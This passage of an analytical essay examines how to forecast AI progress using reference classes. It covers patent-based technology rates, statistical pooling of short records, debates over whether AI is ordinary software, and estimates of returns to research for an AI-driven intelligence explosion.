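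Singh and colleagues used those 30 to predict rates for 1,757 technology domains, which cover 97% of the American patent system and are each defined by a function and the knowledge used to perform it. They estimated each domain's rate from the centrality of its patents, a measure of their importance in the network of patent citations. The method builds on *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020), which compared possible predictors by repeatedly fitting them to some of the data and testing them on the rest. The most reliable predictor was the centrality of the patents that a domain's own patents cite, which accounted for 64% of the variance in measured rates.

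The MIT News article *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which summarizes the published results, reports that more than 80% of domains have predicted improvement rates below 25% a year. At 25%, a 100-fold gain takes over 20 years. The predicted rates range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for systems that exchange information across several channels. The number of patents in a domain was a poor predictor of how fast it improves.

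Magee says that most domains predicted to improve faster than computer chips depend mainly on software and algorithms. This does not by itself show that software belongs at the top of the range, because the patent method predicts the improvement of a whole technology, whatever the cause. The threefold estimate of algorithmic progress in language models covers only better methods, so it is not directly comparable to the fastest domain's predicted rate of about 3.2 times a year, though the two figures are close.

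The software rates are only predictions, because long measured records of software are rare. They depend on centrality meaning the same thing for software as for the technologies with measurements, and it might not. Software patents could cite central patents simply because programs have uses in many industries, and programmers publish many advances in journals or open-source code without patenting them. The slow progress of compilers and many textbook algorithms is also evidence against a uniformly high rate.

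The patent study is still useful for showing how technologies differ. Someone who knows only that a technology has patents should expect a rate below 25% a year, but allow for a small chance of a rate many times higher.

### Combining a technology's own rate with its class

Farmer and Lafond pooled errors across technologies, but not rates. Their central forecast for solar panels uses only the average yearly change in solar prices, and other technologies affect only its margin of error. That is reasonable with 33 yearly changes, but with four, the average could be far from the true rate, and ignoring the rates of similar technologies would waste information.

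Partial pooling combines the two. Suppose that the true log rates of technologies in a class are spread around a mean *M* with standard deviation *w*. The technology being forecast has *n* yearly changes, with average *r* and volatility *K*. Here improvement counts as positive. The forecaster then has two estimates of its true rate:

- its own average, *r*, which misses the true rate with variance *K*²/*n*;
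- the class mean, *M*, which misses it with variance *w*², because members of the class differ.

If the errors are independent, the most precise combination weights each estimate by one divided by its variance. The weight on the technology's own record is therefore

(*n*/*K*²) / (*n*/*K*² + 1/*w*²) = *w*² / (*w*² + *K*²/*n*)

and the combined estimate is

*M* + weight × (*r* − *M*)

Kahneman and Tversky's correction for an expert's estimate has the same form, but its weight depends on how well past predictions matched outcomes. Here the forecaster can calculate the weight from the spread and volatility of the records.

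In an invented example, a program's efficiency has improved about threefold a year for four years, or by 1.1 a year in natural logarithms. Its *K* is 0.6, so *K*²/*n* is 0.09. The class mean is 0.5, or about 1.6 times a year. The estimate for the program depends on how much members of the class differ.

| | Class mean alone | Similar class (*w* = 0.25) | Mixed class (*w* = 0.6) | Own record alone |
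|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on own record | 0% | 41% | 80% | 100% |
| Estimated log rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Improvement per year | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 2.7 times | 3.0 times |
| Years to a 100-fold gain | 9.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

When the class members have similar rates, a program whose average differs from theirs is more likely to have had a few lucky years, so the estimate moves more than halfway towards the class mean. When their rates vary widely, a rate of 1.1 is not surprising, and the program's own record gets most of the weight. The class also counts for less as the record gets longer. With 16 yearly changes, the program's record would get 74% of the weight in the similar class and 94% in the mixed one.

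Pooling also narrows the margin of error. The variance of the combined rate is *K*²/*n* times the weight on the program's own record. If the forecaster knows *K*, a five-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 7.5 using the program's record alone, 6.7 with the mixed class and 5.2 with the similar one. The error is large even with the similar class because much of it comes from future shocks, which no reference class can remove.

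The autocorrelation in Farmer and Lafond's data reduces the weight on a short record, because four years in which luck carries over from one to the next contain less information than four independent years. With *θ* at 0.63, the variance of the program's own average is about 1.7 times *K*²/*n*. The weight on its own record then falls from 41% to 29% in the similar class and from 80% to 70% in the mixed one, and the estimated log rates become 0.68 and 0.92. Many estimates of AI progress come as a single fitted rate with an interval, without separate yearly changes. For these, a forecaster can replace *K*²/*n* with the square of the estimate's standard error.

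### How much a mixed class should count

Partial pooling partly protects a forecaster from a badly chosen class. Suppose someone adds many slow technologies to the class in the example, and the mean drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If *w* stayed at 0.25, the estimated log rate would fall by 0.18. If *w* rose to 0.6, the estimate would fall by only 0.06. Adding dissimilar technologies usually raises *w*, so the class loses influence as it becomes less relevant. This protection fails if the forecaster adds hundreds of slow technologies that closely resemble one another. They would lower the mean and might also reduce *w*, even if none had much in common with the program.

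The spread *w* is also hard to estimate. Measured rates vary more than true rates because each contains its own error, so a forecaster must subtract the average *K*²/*n* from the variance of the measured rates. Suppose five technologies have measured rates with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each has the same *K*²/*n* as the program, 0.09. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.25 leaves 0.16, which gives a *w* of 0.4 and a weight of 64% on the program's own record. But a standard deviation estimated from five values is very uncertain. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for *w* runs from about zero to 1.4, which corresponds to a weight from about zero to 96%. With so few comparable technologies, the forecaster chooses *w* largely by judgement, and ought to show how the date changes with it.

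The formula works best when rates in the class follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Rates in the patent domains don't, since most are slow and a few are extremely fast. Textbook algorithms are even further from a bell shape, because many families are stagnant and a minority improve extremely fast. In classes like these, the formula can pull the estimate for a truly fast technology too far towards a mean that few members are near. It may be better to divide the class into slow and fast groups and estimate the chance that the technology belongs to each.

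When calculating the class mean, a forecaster can give full weight to the technologies most like the one being forecast and less weight to the others. Suppose the logarithm of a solver's performance rose by 0.60 a year and that of a compiler's by 0.04. Their ordinary average is 0.32, but if the compiler counts half as much as the solver, the average is 0.41. These weights are judgements, so the forecaster should set them before seeing how they affect the forecast. The forecaster can also avoid depending on one choice of class by averaging complete forecasts from several classes.

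A more systematic method predicts a separate mean for each technology from its characteristics, as Singh and colleagues did with patents. The predicted rate replaces *M*, and *w* becomes the spread of true rates around the predictions. A predictor that explains 64% of the variance reduces that spread by 40%. In the example with five technologies, *w* would fall from 0.4 to 0.24 and the weight on the program's own record from 64% to 39%, so with a good predictor, a broad class can get more weight than a short record. To use this method for software, someone would have to measure enough programs over long periods to find out whether patent centrality, or anything else, predicts how fast they improve.

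## Whether AI belongs in one class with other software

A forecaster who pools AI's short record with the records of similar technologies has to decide which technologies are similar. Solvers, chess programs and compilers are candidates, since they also run on computers and improve through better methods. Including them lengthens the record but lowers the average rate of improvement.

### Definition and predictive value

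AI is software by most definitions. A language model, like a word processor, combines data with code. Its data is a large set of stored numbers, which the code uses in calculations. But a member of a category isn't necessarily typical of it. The average weight of mammals, for example, is a poor guide to the weight of a whale.

A forecaster needs to find out whether knowing that a program is AI improves predictions of its progress. In an invented example, AI systems make up a fifth of all programs with good records, and the average log rate is 0.5 a year for the whole group, 0.9 for AI and 0.4 for other software. For a new AI system with no record of its own, the expected wait for a 100-fold gain is 9.2 years using the whole group's average and 5.1 years using AI's. If AI and other software had the same average, separating them would not change the central forecast, even if AI were unusual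 in other ways.

The gap also has to be large enough to measure. If the rates of four AI records have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average has a standard error of 0.2. A gap of 0.5 would be distinguishable from that error, but 0.1 would not.

Whether AI belongs in one class with other software can depend on what is being forecast. AI might improve much faster than other software while companies take just as long to adopt it. Forecasters would then put AI in its own class when predicting improvement but group it with other software when predicting adoption.

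### Shared chips and shared methods

AI and other software depend on the same advances in chips, and the code that trains a neural network is a conventional program. Their progress should therefore tend to speed up and slow down together, which is a reason to keep them in one class.

Types of software that share causes of progress can still improve at different average rates. Compilers and mixed-integer solvers relied on the same generations of processors, yet the solvers improved far faster. AI also shares less hardware with other software than it once did, because developers train large models on graphics processors and other specialised chips, while solvers mostly run on ordinary processors. Records of other software are therefore more useful for judging how progress responds to a hardware slowdown than for estimating AI's average rate of progress.

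### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson said in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that the most reasonable default was to expect AI to progress as computer science and other technologies had in the past. His main reason was that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that progress usually comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones. The best locomotive available, for example, has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement.

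Lumpiness matters because it affects the chance that a technology arrives much earlier than expected. Hanson considered a technology expected to take two centuries. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, but if it depends on many small steps, it will take close to two centuries. The table extends his example, with equal advances arriving at random and an average total wait of 200 years.

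| Advances still needed | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.08% |

A forecaster who takes the average wait from one reference class and the lumpiness from another can therefore misjudge the probability of an early date by a factor of 100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated this with Hanson a decade earlier, offered a counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better without it. Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change anyone's view of the usual size of advances, just as one big earthquake should not change the estimated distribution of earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He accepted that AlphaGo, the earlier version, was a large advance, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

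Hanson also compared the AI boom of 2019 with earlier ones, when demonstrations had impressed people just as much, and put human-level AI at least a century away. That comparison is harder to defend now. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes how generative AI has matched human performance on one task after another, so researchers keep having to write harder tests. Hanson's point about lumpiness does not depend on his timeline, though, and can be tested separately.

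### Whether citations can settle the question

Hanson proposed testing whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy by checking whether a few papers collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields.

The comparison relies on a regularity in scientific citations. In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The results for different fields then fell on nearly the same lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. One of their categories was a branch of computer science, whose 704 papers from 1999 averaged 8.49 citations. The variance of the logarithms was about 1.3. On a lognormal curve with that variance, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations. If machine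 learning had twice the variance, its top 1% would receive about 24%, a difference that would be easy to detect in a large set of papers.

Hanson overstated the case in the 2019 interview when he described the lumpiness of citations as independent of field. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked the claim on a larger scale and concluded that it was "not warranted". Many fields had fairly similar distributions, but a good number were exceptions. Machine learning could be another exception, and the computer-science papers from 1999 are too old to show whether it is. Hanson's evidence concerned academia in general, and nobody seems to have published the comparison he proposed for recent machine learning.

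Even a clear result might reveal little about capability. Hanson noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The year's most important paper would then collect a similar share of citations whether it improved performance by 10% or a thousandfold. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

Another objection, from a reader of Hanson's proposal, was that the first nuclear bomb combined many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion alone but which together took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. A field can therefore have evenly spread citations and still produce a sudden jump in what its technology can do. A different reader argued that companies keep their most valuable work secret. Hanson answered that people who claim rapid, lumpy progress usually point to published results,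 so those results are a fair test of the claim. His answer does not cover advances that companies use without publishing.

Researchers may also cite gains that are not real. In JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, Davis Blalock, then a graduate student at MIT, says that some improvements come from tweaks rather than the innovation their inventors credit, and that others may not exist. Citation habits also differ, as the average age of the work cited in AI papers fell from 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022 but stayed the same in the rest of computer science. If AI researchers stop citing papers sooner, citation counts over a fixed number of years are not comparable between the two fields.

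Measurements of efficiency avoid these problems, and they suggest that AI's progress has been quite lumpy. In the MIT experiments on small models, just two changes accounted for most of the gain since 2012. But progress in other software is lumpy too. Textbook algorithms rarely improve, and CPLEX's speed jumped suddenly. So even if Hanson is wrong about how smooth AI's progress is, lumpiness is a reason to allow a wider margin of error for both AI and other software, not to separate them.

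### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with technologies as different as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call these technologies normal even though they transformed society. They predict that AI will also have transformative effects, but over decades, because methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. Narayanan gives examples in slides for a talk on the essay. A large language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption begins when individuals use such tools to make simple apps, and it continues as people and organisations adapt.

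Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. A forecaster therefore cannot use their comparison of AI with electricity to predict slow progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI.

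Narayanan and Kapoor accept that benchmarks measure progress in methods but object to treating them as measures of progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam emphasises knowledge of the law over practical skills that are much harder to test. The score is therefore weak evidence about how well the model could practise law.

Narayanan and Kapoor do make some claims about capability, and these need separate evidence. One commentary, *Lab vs. Life*, interprets the essay as arguing that benchmarks have led people to overestimate both how fast AI has been advancing and how useful it is. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The history of electric motors in factories is not evidence for or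 against either prediction.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers can't correct the failures of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent until they occur in real use. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. This limit should matter most for skills that a system can learn only once people use it, and much less in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

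Narayanan and Kapoor give some data on AI adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but the next 100 million apparently took another year.

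These figures are from the technology's first few years, and one of them also supports a different reading. According to the guide, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select them automatically. Some barriers to adoption are features of a product, which a company can change overnight. Others, such as professional liability and the way a hospital organises its work, depend on many people and change slowly. The history of electricity is most relevant to the barriers that change slowly. Baily and colleagues describe how factory owners who replaced steam-driven belts with electric motors gained both from the motors and from redesigning their factories.

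The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The objection is sound, because if adoption would start slowly whether or not AI turned out to be exceptional, a slow start is weak evidence for either possibility. But a slow start is still useful for forecasting the next few years, which both sides expect to look similar. For forecasts several decades ahead, the comparison with electricity rests much more on judgement.

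Another critique, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, raises the concern that earlier technologies offer no example of what happens if AI replaces much of people's thinking. Electricity replaced muscle power and left people to do the thinking. Narayanan's comments seem to allow for systems that could substitute for people in much of their work within a few decades. He and Kapoor concede part of the criticism. They do not claim to see beyond a certain point, and they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

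The guide also contains a small piece of evidence for choosing a different class for each question. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast AI progress up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, and that Kokotajlo agrees. He is only one forecaster, and he became well known partly because he had been right. But his results fit the view that AI's own record is a better guide to its future capabilities than to its effects on society.

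### Trained systems and written programs

David Manheim argued for separating AI from software in *AI is not software* (2024). Programmers decide what a computer should do and write instructions for it, whereas the developers of a generative model choose a structure and some training data. An algorithm then "grows" the model, which is a huge set of numbers that no person chose.

Generative models are also developed differently from other software. Programmers of conventional software know what features they are adding and can check them with unit tests, which compare the program's output in selected cases with the correct result. A generative model has no specification of its features, and its developers often discover what it can do only by testing it after training. When the model makes a mistake, they cannot find and correct a faulty line of code, so they train it further or change the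 instructions that users give it.

In comments on *AI is not software*, several readers replied that Manheim had described an unusual kind of software. One pointed out that ordinary programs also contain data, can produce random output and often fail in ways their programmers never intended. Another preferred the narrower claim that some intuitions about software do not hold for all software. A third suggested that an AI system is software in the way that a person is chemistry. The description is true, but chemistry is rarely the best way to explain a person's decisions.

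Manheim accepted the comparison with chemistry and conceded that he had misstated his case. In a second essay, *Technologies and Terminology*, he proposed the name "deepware" for trained models and argued that the category was useful however software was defined. He used an argument from Abram Demski, an AI researcher who helped with the essay. Someone in the early days of computing could have insisted, correctly, that software was only hardware in a particular state, but would not have foreseen the profession of programmer or how complex programs would become.

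Demski's argument is about prediction, so it is directly relevant to the choice of class. However, it relies on one example, which he chose after the outcome was known, and neither he nor Manheim estimates how much faster a trained system should improve. A forecaster who uses their distinctions has to work out what each one implies for the forecast.

The clearest reason to separate AI from other software when forecasting capability is the way developers make trained systems. A solver improves when programmers find a better way to solve problems, but a model also improves when its developer trains it on more data with more computation, so its progress depends far more on budgets.

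The lack of a specification for an AI model's abilities mainly affects a forecast's margin of error. A software company can announce a feature and then build it, but a model's developers may not know which abilities the next version will have. Forecasters can predict a model's average score more confidently than the date it will first do a particular job.

The difficulty of correcting individual errors matters most for adoption. A model's average performance could rise quickly while rare, serious mistakes persist, and those mistakes may determine whether a hospital can use it. One reader compared today's models to early electronics, whose vacuum tubes blew so often that unreliability seemed inherent in the technology. Manheim agreed that the problem might be temporary but doubted it.

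Another reader noted that engineers usually place a trained model inside conventional software, which can restrict the model's actions or take over when it seems likely to fail. A forecast for a self-driving car may therefore need two reference classes, AI for the model and other safety-critical software for the system around it.

Other software has no typical rate of improvement, so the practical options for a forecaster are AI's own record and that of the few kinds of software that have improved at a similar pace.

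### Rapid growth in investment

AI also differs from other software in that companies have put far more resources into it than into any solver or compiler. Baily and colleagues link the heavy computation that leading generative models need to a massive increase in spending on data centres and chips.

A commenter asked Hanson how large AI's share of world output would have to be, compared with its share in earlier booms, before he stopped using those booms as a guide. Hanson replied that there was no threshold. An unusually large increase would make the earlier cases less comparable, but not worthless. He also thought the rapid progress in image recognition looked less exceptional after accounting for the hardware and other resources devoted to it.

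That adjustment is sensible, and it brings AI closer to other software for forecasts of efficiency. In logarithmic terms, about 59% of the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute comes from increased computation. The remaining threefold gain comes from better methods and is the figure to compare with a solver's 1.8.

A forecast of capability should count all of the 15-fold growth, including the part due to spending. Treating AI as a separate class captures this growth only while spending keeps rising at the same pace. A forecaster who expects spending to level off should model spending directly, because a separate class would project the past growth forward without showing its sources.

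AI research may also differ from other software research in how it is organised. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes AI research as radically unlike other sciences in its approach and connects its rapid success with benchmarking. Shared tests let researchers compare methods quickly and copy whatever works. But SAT researchers also held competitions on shared problems, and chess programmers had public rating lists. Benchmarking may help explain why these two fields progressed faster than the median textbook algorithm, which would be a reason to class AI with them.

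### One model for many tasks

A single update can make a language model better at translation, programming and chemistry, whereas improving a chess program does not make it better at scheduling airline crews. Ho and colleagues placed scores from 38 tests on one scale of capability, which suggests that a given model's scores tend to rise together.

A common cause like this has two opposite effects on a forecast. It helps with a new task that has no history, because the forecaster can start from the progress of the underlying models. But it makes the evidence from many tasks less plentiful than it appears. If *n* records have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they contain about as much information on the average rate as

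*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent records. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), that is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Ten rising benchmark scores would then be worth little more than one. Records from older software are less correlated with these scores, so a few of them may add more information than another ten benchmarks, provided that they are similar enough to be relevant.

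Researchers have disagreed about whether broad systems would replace specialised ones. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* responds to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate companies, much as programmers now build large systems from modules. Rohin Shah replied that systems trained as a whole had already outperformed structured ones in vision and language. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar abilities, combining them would be more efficient.

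Hanson complained that people concerned about AI risk too often dismissed the record of software and business. He wrote that novices regularly overestimate how easy it is to build a large system without much internal structure, and that even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of structure.

Later developments have supported the critics' view of how broad a single model can be. Baily and colleagues note that generative systems can produce computer code, chemical structures and mathematical proofs. Hanson's point still applies to finished products, which usually combine a model with databases, security checks and other conventional software. Breadth is therefore a strong reason to treat AI separately when forecasting what models can do, but a weaker one when forecasting how quickly a company can build and maintain a product.

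### The AI effect and the boundaries of the class

A forecaster who treats AI separately has to say which past technologies count as AI. Bender (2026), a linguist, points out that the term covers unrelated technologies and still has no precise definition. Her examples include programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and recommend products. Baily and colleagues limited their study to generative AI partly because the varied uses of "AI" make it hard to discuss all their effects coherently.

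The membership of the class also changes over time, because people often stop calling a method AI once it works well, a habit known as the AI effect. AI Productivity's news item *Essay Argues "AI" Is an Ideology Selling Itself as Technology* summarises an essay in which Rob Mealey describes several such cycles since the 1950s. Each began with grand predictions and ended with useful tools that people renamed search algorithms, enterprise software or compilers. The item is a thin source for the history, but the resulting bias is easy to show.

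Suppose ten projects are called AI at first. Four of them improve at a log rate of 0.6 a year and six at 0.1, while ten other programs improve at 0.2. People then stop calling the four successful projects AI. These figures are all invented.

| | Average rate of AI | Average rate of other software |
|---|---|---|
| By original membership | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| By present label | 0.10 | 0.31 |

AI improved one and a half times as fast as other software, but using today's labels makes it seem to have improved only a third as fast. This raises the expected wait for a 100-fold gain from 15 years to 46.

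The bias does not always have this effect, because a method can become useful and lose the name of AI without improving quickly afterwards. Compilers, one of Mealey's examples, improved slowly. Renaming can also add technologies to the class, both slow and fast, because companies have a reason to call ordinary software AI when investors are eager to fund it.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by fixing the class's membership at the start of each record. A technology that researchers considered AI in 1970 stays in the class, whatever people call it now, and so do projects that failed. But a class that includes both chess search and language models combines methods with little in common. Its record is more useful for estimating how often AI research has met its goals than for forecasting how fast language models will improve. A class defined by a particular method is safer for that forecast.

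### General-purpose technologies

Economists group technologies by their effects on the economy, and these groups are another set of possible reference classes for AI. A general-purpose technology has wide uses, leads to many further innovations and keeps improving. Baily and colleagues give the electric dynamo as an example. They contrast it with the light bulb, which raised productivity as workplaces installed it but had no further direct effect once nearly every workplace had one. They also describe a class of inventions that make research more efficient, such as the compound microscope.

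"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI has characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and an aid to invention. If so, its economic effects could last longer than those of the light bulb. An aid to invention could raise growth for longer still, because it makes new ideas easier to find. AI that helps researchers improve AI would be a special case, since it would speed up its own progress.

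Their evidence was early and mostly qualitative, as they acknowledge. They cite studies from 2023 in which AI assistance made call-centre workers 14% more productive and helped programmers finish a task 56% faster. But in a 2025 McKinsey survey, mainly of large companies, more than 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on their company's overall earnings. Gains on single tasks may not have raised company earnings, or may have raised them too little to notice.

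Baily and colleagues point out that past productivity growth already includes the effects of computers, the internet and earlier machine learning, and that those effects are fading. If generative AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth while the contribution of older technologies falls by 0.3 points (invented figures), growth rises by only 0.2 points. A forecaster who added AI's full contribution to the historical trend would overstate the change.

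General-purpose technologies have a serious weakness as a reference class. Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of 16 examples, from the domestication of plants to the internet. Historians chose them because they had changed the world. The list leaves out technologies that looked equally promising and then disappointed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a promising technology becomes a general-purpose one. The definition also requires continued improvement, which is one of the things a forecaster wants to predict. The class is more useful for estimating how long AI's effects would take to appear if it proves to be a general-purpose technology than for estimating the chance that it will.

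### The grouping for each kind of forecast

| Forecast | Grouping that the evidence favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: how fast will the computation needed for a result fall? | AI's own record, pooled with fast-improving software such as solvers. For the cost of copying an existing ability, AI alone. | The lower estimates for AI overlap with the solver records, but solvers have no counterpart to distillation. |
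| Benchmark capability: when will a model reach a given score? | Recent AI models that share a method | Their progress depends on rapidly growing computation, and one model improves at many tasks together. |
| Adoption: when will most organisations in an industry use AI for a job? | Electricity, computers, the internet and other widely used technologies | Adoption depends on training, regulation and reorganisation, which better models do not remove. |
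| Economic effect: how much will AI raise productivity growth? | General-purpose technologies, with an allowance for the fading effects of earlier computing | AI shows signs of belonging to this class, but the class contains only successes. |

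## Using the research record of other software to forecast AI that improves AI

People did almost all the research behind the software records that a forecaster might use for AI. Making solvers faster, for example, did not increase the number of programmers available to improve them. AI could break this pattern, because a good enough model can do some of the research that produces the next one. Once AI does much of that work, the old rate of improvement may no longer apply, even if the forecaster took it from a well-chosen reference class.

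Software's rate of improvement depends on how fast research effort grows and how much progress each increase in effort brings. Automation would change the first, but it might not change the second. Suppose a hypothetical program's efficiency and the size of its research team have both doubled every two years. If AI then makes the effective team double every six months, the old efficiency trend no longer applies, but a forecaster can still assume that each doubling of effort doubles efficiency. Forecasters can use the research record of other software to estimate this relation between effort and progress.

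### Why progress speeds up or slows down

Economists summarise the relation in a number called returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done on a program makes it four times as efficient. The usual model, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, is

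growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> × *I*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is efficiency, *I* is current research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time hinder one another. Returns to research equal *λ* / *β*.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example in which AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is harder to achieve. The example measures progress in research papers, and each AI researcher writes one a month.

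| | *r* = 0.63 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| First doubling (1 AI researcher) | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second doubling (2 AI researchers) | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third doubling (4 AI researchers) | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

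In this model, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The right-hand column would reach infinite efficiency after eight months, which is impossible, so *r* has to fall at some point. Slowing progress can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

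### Estimates from other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated *r* for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. They had detailed data for only one, the chess program Stockfish. They converted its Elo gains into equivalent gains in speed and measured research effort by the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, the network its developers use to test changes. For each of the other four, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting how many people had published papers on the subject. With so little data, they started from a wide range of possible values for *r*, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used the average rate to narrow it.

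| Software | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest figure. Erdil and colleagues assumed that SAT algorithms double in speed every two years. They inferred this from Moore's law and from Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. If solving times instead fell by 19% a year, as Grace found in competitions, *r* would be about 40% lower.

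A quick way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% / 23%, or about 2.4, three times the result of the full statistical model. Forethought uses this method for algorithms in general. It divides the 28% yearly improvement of Sherry and Thompson's median family of textbook algorithms by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees, and gets an *r* of around 4. But 28% is the rate for problems with a billion items. The same division gives about 2 for a million items and 0.9 for a thousand, so whether *r* is above or below 1 depends on the size of the problem.

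Estimates for wider classes vary even more. Erdil and colleagues estimate an *r* of about 0.25 for productivity across the American economy, while Forethought cites a figure of about 7 for computer hardware, which it says may be too high. A forecaster would expect automated research to slow down quickly if they grouped AI with the whole economy, but to speed up if they grouped it with chips.

### From image classifiers to self-improving AI

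Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4, which it considers the best available, and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
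| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2, and gives a chance of about 60% that *r* is above 1. An earlier, rougher estimate by Forethought was 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with constant hardware.

The final *r* is close to the starting value only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. The first adjustment doubles *r*, a factor Forethought chose as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other adjustments unchanged, the final *r* would be about 1.0 using 1.7, about 1.5 using 2.5, and about 0.6 without this adjustment.

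The choice of software matters just as much. Scaling the other estimates by the same proportion gives about 0.7 for chess, 0.9 for linear programming, 1.4 for reinforcement learning and 3.0 for SAT solvers. These figures are only illustrative, because Forethought designed the adjustments for neural networks. A forecaster who thinks AI research most resembles work on chess programs would expect progress to slow, while one who thinks it most resembles work on SAT solvers would expect it to accelerate rapidly.

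How much *r* affects the date depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. Forethought assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises the pace of progress by only about 23%, because they get in one another's way and share the same computing power for experiments. The table shows how long a 100-fold gain would take if the first doubling took a month and *r* stayed constant.

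| *r* | Pace doubles with the number of researchers | Pace rises by 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45 years | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 1.2 | 4.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 3.6 | 2.4 months | 4.5 months |

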